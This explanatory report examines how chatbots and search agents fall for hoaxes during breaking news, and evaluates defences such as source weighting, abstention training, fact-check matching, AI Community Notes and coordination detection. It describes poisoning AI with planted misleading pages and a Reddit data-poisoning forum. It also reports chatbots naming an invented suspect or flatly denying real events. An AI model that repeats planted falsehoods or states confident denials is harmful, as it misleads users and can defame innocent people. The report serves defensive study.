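All six models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how they used that information. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record, while Qwen3.8 ignored it. The older GPT-5.4 gave more weight to whether the reports were independent. GPT-6 Sol also responded to independence in a simpler comparison, where separate observations shifted its choices by 42 points more than two people passing on the same observation.

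These differences don't show steady progress from older to newer models. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a larger effect isn't always better. The disputed scenarios had no correct answer, and even a source with a good record is sometimes wrong.

Prompts changed some models' behavior. For Qwen3.5 27B, restating the facts about each source increased the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing those facts into a table and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points. The prompts had little effect on the smaller Qwen3.5 9B. In both cases the researchers supplied each source's record and said which reports shared an origin. A search engine would have to find this information itself, which is much harder in the first hour after an attack.

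### Searches, pictures and people who adapt

Most of these experiments give the model a few passages and don't let it search for more. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) instead let models search a small artificial internet in which one false article appeared at the top of the results. In one case, GPT-4o read that article, stopped searching and gave the false answer with 90% confidence, although three accurate articles were available. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false answer.

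One misleading page can also affect systems that write long research reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), adding a single misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Yet several models consistently classified the documents as misleading when asked to check them directly. Recognizing a misleading document when asked therefore didn't guarantee that a system would avoid using it, and the same may be true of satire.

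Search ranking also matters, because a hoax's wording can affect a model only if the model retrieves the hoax. When Reichman and colleagues added sarcastic passages to a searchable collection, those passages made up 4.5% of the text but between 10% and 16% of the top results, depending on the search program. That collection was fixed, and *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) also relied mainly on stored web results, about 30% of which contained only snippets. According to the paper, this setup misses live changes in ranking, signals of how recent a page is and competition between websites for the top places.

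The main experiments on source, tone and repetition also used only text, so they can't explain mistakes about pictures and videos, such as Grok's palm tree answer. Testing real photographs with false captions would be especially useful, since the Hyde posts often include them.

People who adapt to the system are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A website owner who learns that models favor relevant pages can put the reader's likely question at the top of a page, as Wan and colleagues did. Metales and colleagues tested a simple version of such an opponent. Their check for new names and numbers caught 91% of phi4's ordinary rewrites, but 74% when they told phi4 to add three or four invented details to each one. They made a single attempt with fixed instructions, whereas a prankster can ask a chatbot about the hoax, see that it failed and try again.

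## Methods tested for teaching AI systems to spot hoaxes

Developers can respond to these weaknesses by training the model differently, choosing better material for it to read, looking for groups of accounts that post together, or having the system wait before it answers. Few published tests involve a hoax that was still spreading. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 215 papers from 2019 to 2024 and named real-time monitoring as a critical gap. Most newer tests also use old claims or fixed sets of questions.

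### Training models to use sources

A search system can take the publisher into account before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon added a reliability score for each type of source to the ranking formula, so that a clinical guideline could outrank an AI-generated post on the same topic. They tested the formula by planting weak documents already labeled by source type, and they caution that their results apply only to that situation. Real hoaxes don't come with such labels. The fracking software company that reposted The Onion's article about eating rocks would probably have counted as an ordinary business, and the site that invented Edward Crabtree was only hours old.

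A stricter option is to search only approved sites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the trade-off, which is that a curated collection can be trusted but can't cover every question. On the night of the Bondi Beach attack, a system limited to Australia's main broadcasters could have found Ahmed al-Ahmed's name by about 11 p.m. and would not have retrieved the Crabtree article, but it would also have missed the first witness posts.

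Developers can also train the model itself. Schuster and colleagues made a small model less sensitive to repetition by fine-tuning it, but they tested it on invented tables that already named their sources. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for answers its evidence supports, and reports that hallucinations, or invented answers, fell nearly fivefold.

The training in *EvidenceRL* might keep a model from inventing details, but it wouldn't stop the model from repeating a hoax such as the Crabtree article. It rewards a model only for following its evidence, and a model also needs to learn to judge whether that evidence is reliable.

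### Training models to say they don't know

Ordinary training can encourage a model to guess, since guessing gives it a better chance of being right than not answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by giving the model some reward for answering "I don't know".

In a simple version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.3. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it does better to answer only when p is above 0.3. Raising the reward for "I don't know" makes the model more cautious. In the paper, moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. The datasets included math problems, where nobody is planting false answers.

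*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a training method in which the model answers the same question several times and is rewarded for keeping an answer only when most of its attempts agree. This method balanced helpfulness and truthfulness better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a reasonable sign that it knows something from training, but a poor sign that a web page is true. A model that reads the Crabtree article and answers ten times may well say "Crabtree" every time. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) warns more generally that declining to answer doesn't eliminate factual errors and that a model's confidence may reflect biases in its data. To train a model for breaking news, developers would need examples in which the search results agree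 but still provide too little evidence to support an answer.

### Matching posts to fact checks

Fact-check matching starts with a collection of claims that people have already investigated. Software converts each claim and each new post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the claims whose numbers are closest to the post's. The dataset for *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a research competition, has 206,000 fact-checked claims and 28,000 social media posts. *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes an entry that returned up to ten ranked fact checks for each post, sometimes in a different language from the post.

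*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Without help, the standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers supplied summaries of the closest PolitiFact articles, scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. Extra reasoning raised F1 by only about 0.06 on average.

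Those results are close to a best case. Every claim in the test had its own article in the database, the software put that article among the top six 98% of the time, and each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The models mostly had to recognize the right article and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues say they didn't test breaking news.

An old fact check is useful against a recycled hoax, such as the Sam Hyde joke, even when the spelling changes. When a name is new, the software may return fact checks about other shootings. A model could sensibly treat these as a reason to be careful, but it could also treat them as evidence that the new name is false. It would then wrongly dismiss the actual suspect's name when the police release it. Lists of hoax names carry the same risk.

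Open web search provides some of the benefit without a special database. With search, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.50, and 46% of its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article. Google's search-enabled models did worse than the same models without search and rarely cited anything.

### AI-written Community Notes

X shows a Community Note widely only when contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes but having only people rate them. X began admitting AI writers that September.

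The largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, uses two versions of Grok. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which runs the program, but they have published its code. Grok, the chatbot that named Crabtree, therefore also writes many of the corrections. Human raters assess the Community Writer's notes before the public sees them, while Grok's replies appear immediately.

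When the program decides which posts deserve a note, it considers, among other facts, whether the author is a known parody account. If a draft note says that a picture is old or out of context, the program requires the linked source to contain exactly the same picture. This check should work well against the familiar photographs of Hyde.

Earlier studies suggest that the notes slow the spread of false posts. Miller and colleagues cite one that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62%. But a note doesn't help a chatbot that receives the post's text without the note.

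The notes also appear slowly compared with how fast a prank spreads. AI writers can't see a post until X puts it on a list of candidates, based on requests for notes and questions such as "is this true?" On the largest list, a tenth of the posts appeared within nine minutes of being posted, but the median post took 185 minutes. Grok picked up the Crabtree story in less time than that. A note then needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

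Independent evidence is more mixed. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and published 1,614 notes. Raters across the political spectrum judged these more helpful than human notes. However, only 13% qualified for public display, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts. The human notes had usually been written first, and later notes attract fewer ratings, so the lower figure doesn't show that the AI notes were worse.

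The AI's advantage was clearest on subjects with established authorities, such as health, and was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Miller and colleagues likewise found that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics. Both studies took place on a live platform, so they are more realistic than the other tests. But they measured whether raters found notes helpful and didn't report separate results for breaking hoaxes.

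### What developers tell their models

Developers also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, version dated November 9) covers claims about anything after May 2026 that Claude can't verify. If Claude can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny these claims, and should direct the user to web search. On contested political questions, it should describe the positions fairly and state settled facts plainly.

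The instructions contain no rule about satire, hoaxes or naming suspects. Claude may still have learned something about all of these in training, so the omission doesn't prove that it handles them badly. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says the published instructions cover Claude's website and mobile apps, but not the service other companies use to access the model.

Anthropic's rule against denying what the model can't check is useful. After the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked several AI systems about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes one as answering, "That didn't happen." A model that followed the rule would have answered that it couldn't tell without searching.

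Other instructions could make hoaxes harder to reject. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That may encourage healthy skepticism about opinion pieces, but during breaking news it could lead a model to discount the broadcaster that is reporting the correct name.

Published instructions also may not match the ones in use. xAI blamed some of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison noticed that this line never appeared in the history of xAI's published instructions. Even an accurate copy shows only what the developer asked for, and in the laboratory experiments, prompts changed some models a lot and others hardly at all.

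### Finding accounts that post together

The methods so far judge a claim or its source. Coordination detection looks at the accounts instead, and asks whether 50 posts are likely to be 50 separate decisions. Most versions follow similar steps:

1. Record the links, hashtags, reposts and wording that each account used, and when.
2. Compare every pair of accounts, giving more weight to rare items than to popular ones.
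3. Estimate how similar each pair would be by chance, given how much the two accounts post.
4. Connect the pairs that are much more similar than that.
5. Look for clusters of connected accounts and read what they posted.

The third step matters because busy accounts overlap by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Cuban influence campaign, in which two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity score, about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

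For example, suppose 1,000 accounts each share five links after an attack, picking at random from 100 equally popular links. These accounts form 499,500 possible pairs.

| Links in common | Chance for one pair | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 23% | About 115,000 |
| At least 2 | 1.9% | About 9,500 |
| At least 3 | 0.06% | About 300 |
| At least 4 | 0.0006% | About 3 |

One pair of accounts with four links in common isn't suspicious, because a crowd of this size should produce about three such pairs. But if the software connects every such pair and finds six accounts that all match one another, those six alone make 15 pairs. Someone should read their posts, which might all blame the same invented suspect.

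Now suppose that 50 of the accounts belong to fans of a comedian, and each fan shares the same four clips as a joke. Nobody organized the fans, but they form 1,225 connected pairs, so they look far more like a campaign than the six pranksters do.

Adjusting for popularity doesn't solve this, because the clips are popular only among the fans. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores topics and communities, so a match may reflect shared interests.

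Timing is of limited use for detecting coordination because fans often react to a new post within minutes of one another. To account for this, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested a chance model that assumes accounts act on a viral item at about the same times as everyone else who shares it. Under this model, the signal from known campaigns disappeared in half of the tests, partly because the data included only a sample of ordinary accounts. Making a detector more lenient to avoid flagging innocent fans can also make it miss real campaigns.

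### How well coordination detection works

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine state-linked influence campaigns. Given one campaign account and one ordinary account, the best version ranked the campaign account as more suspicious about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was close to 100% for a Venezuelan campaign but only 34%, worse than guessing, for one of the Iranian campaigns.

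Those tests also excluded accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts, and only about 10,000 of the 152,000 accounts passed the filters. The filters removed the accounts most likely to matter in the first hour of a prank, such as a new account that blames Sam Hyde once and never posts again.

Small groups are difficult for a mathematical reason too. Iannucci and colleagues analyze a standard test that, for a fairly small group of k accounts among n, works only when

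signal strength > √n ÷ (k − 1)

Signal strength measures how much more closely a group's members act together than expected by chance. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs a strength of 1 to be detected, and a group of 11 needs a strength of 10. The campaigns studied averaged between about 0.4 and 3.4, depending on how chance was modeled, so a group of 11 pranksters would probably go undetected.

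In almost every test, Iannucci and colleagues' software found groups of accounts that were denser than chance predicted, whether or not those groups were the campaign. Finding a cluster is therefore weak evidence of a campaign. The software's best median F1 score for a single kind of action was 0.62, even though it had been told how many accounts to look for.

Detectors of coordinated activity have flagged genuine communities. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) found that one extremely coordinated group consisted of protesting activists. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) examined the ten days that its detector most often misclassified and attributed the errors on three of them to a community reacting to a particular event, as communities do when news breaks.

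Fans can also coordinate deliberately without deceiving anyone. *Multilingualism, Transnationality, and K-pop in the Online #StopAsianHate Movement* (2025) reports that K-pop fans made up more than a quarter of the English-language users in its data on a campaign against anti-Asian hatred. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes fans teaching one another how to raise a video's view count. A detector that flags these fans for coordinating is working correctly, but it can't tell whether their posts are false.

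When pranksters organize in the open, reading their posts may be simpler than comparing accounts. Gray reports that the Reddit forum behind the rabies joke presents itself as a community about data poisoning, which means feeding false material to AI. One post there gave Vice President Vance's age as 205, next to dates of birth and death less than 25 years apart. A model that read the forum's description and a few of its posts would have strong evidence of a prank. It couldn't take every line literally, though, because the forum also claims to be accurate.

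Reddit told Gray that it uses language models to find subtle patterns of coordinated fake behavior, and that recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. It gave no figure for genuine posts removed by mistake. Reading posts also fails when the planning happens in a private chat. It fails too when a joke from the forum reappears as a news article, as the rabies story did, because the article itself then has to be checked.

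### Waiting, and when to name a suspect

Waiting is the simplest method, and the Community Writer, a deployed system, already uses it. If the system first looks at a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. If an earlier note hasn't won enough support, the system reconsiders it after one hour and again after three. In June 2026, raters approved 5.2% of the notes from second attempts and 5.7% of the revisions, compared with about 8 to 10% of the notes from its main lists. The delayed attempts probably involved harder posts, so the lower rates don't mean that waiting made the notes worse.

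How long an AI system should wait depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that giving a suspect's correct name early is worth 1 point, and that naming an innocent person costs 50. If the system's probability of being right is p, naming someone is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 50

on average. Saying "the police haven't named anyone" is worth zero. Naming someone is better only when p is above 50 ÷ 51, or about 98%. In the simple training scheme described earlier, "I don't know" would have to earn 0.98 points instead of 0.3.

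Few early reports could meet that standard. In the earlier example, a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true and each independent report multiplies its odds by five. Five reports raise the probability to about 97%, so the system should still wait. A sixth raises it to about 99%. A public police announcement would normally be enough on its own.

The rule depends on how closely the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model reports 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it loses an average of 4.1 points for each name it gives. Developers would have to compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on recent events, but most of the tests described here used older material.

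The figure of 50 is a judgment about harm, not a measurement, and other kinds of news need different numbers. In general, the confidence needed equals the harm from being wrong divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of being right.

| Statement | Gain if right | Cost if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a suspect | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| Name of an armed suspect still at large | 25 | 50 | 67% |
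| Evacuation order | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Evacuation order, after many false alarms | 50 | 10 | 17% |

These values are also invented, but they show why different questions need different levels of caution. Withholding a suspect's name usually does little harm, because most people can't do anything with it, but someone who isn't told about a wildfire might stay home. A system that waited for 98% confidence before mentioning an evacuation would make fewer mistakes but could do more harm.

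A system with a low threshold can pass on an evacuation order without stating it as fact. It can say that people are reporting an evacuation, that the county hasn't confirmed it and where to check. Similarly, a system that withholds a suspect's name can still report the shooting. Chatbots that denied Charlie Kirk's death or Maduro's capture weren't being cautious, because a denial is also a claim and can be wrong.

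A system should wait until better evidence arrives, rather than for a fixed time. After the Brown University shooting, a system that waited 24 hours and then gave the most repeated name could have accused the wrong man.

Pranksters could also exploit the low threshold for emergencies by inventing evacuation orders. Each false alarm would make people a little less likely to act on the next warning, which is why the last row of the table requires more confidence. A link to the county's emergency page would limit the damage, since anyone who doubted the warning could check it in seconds.
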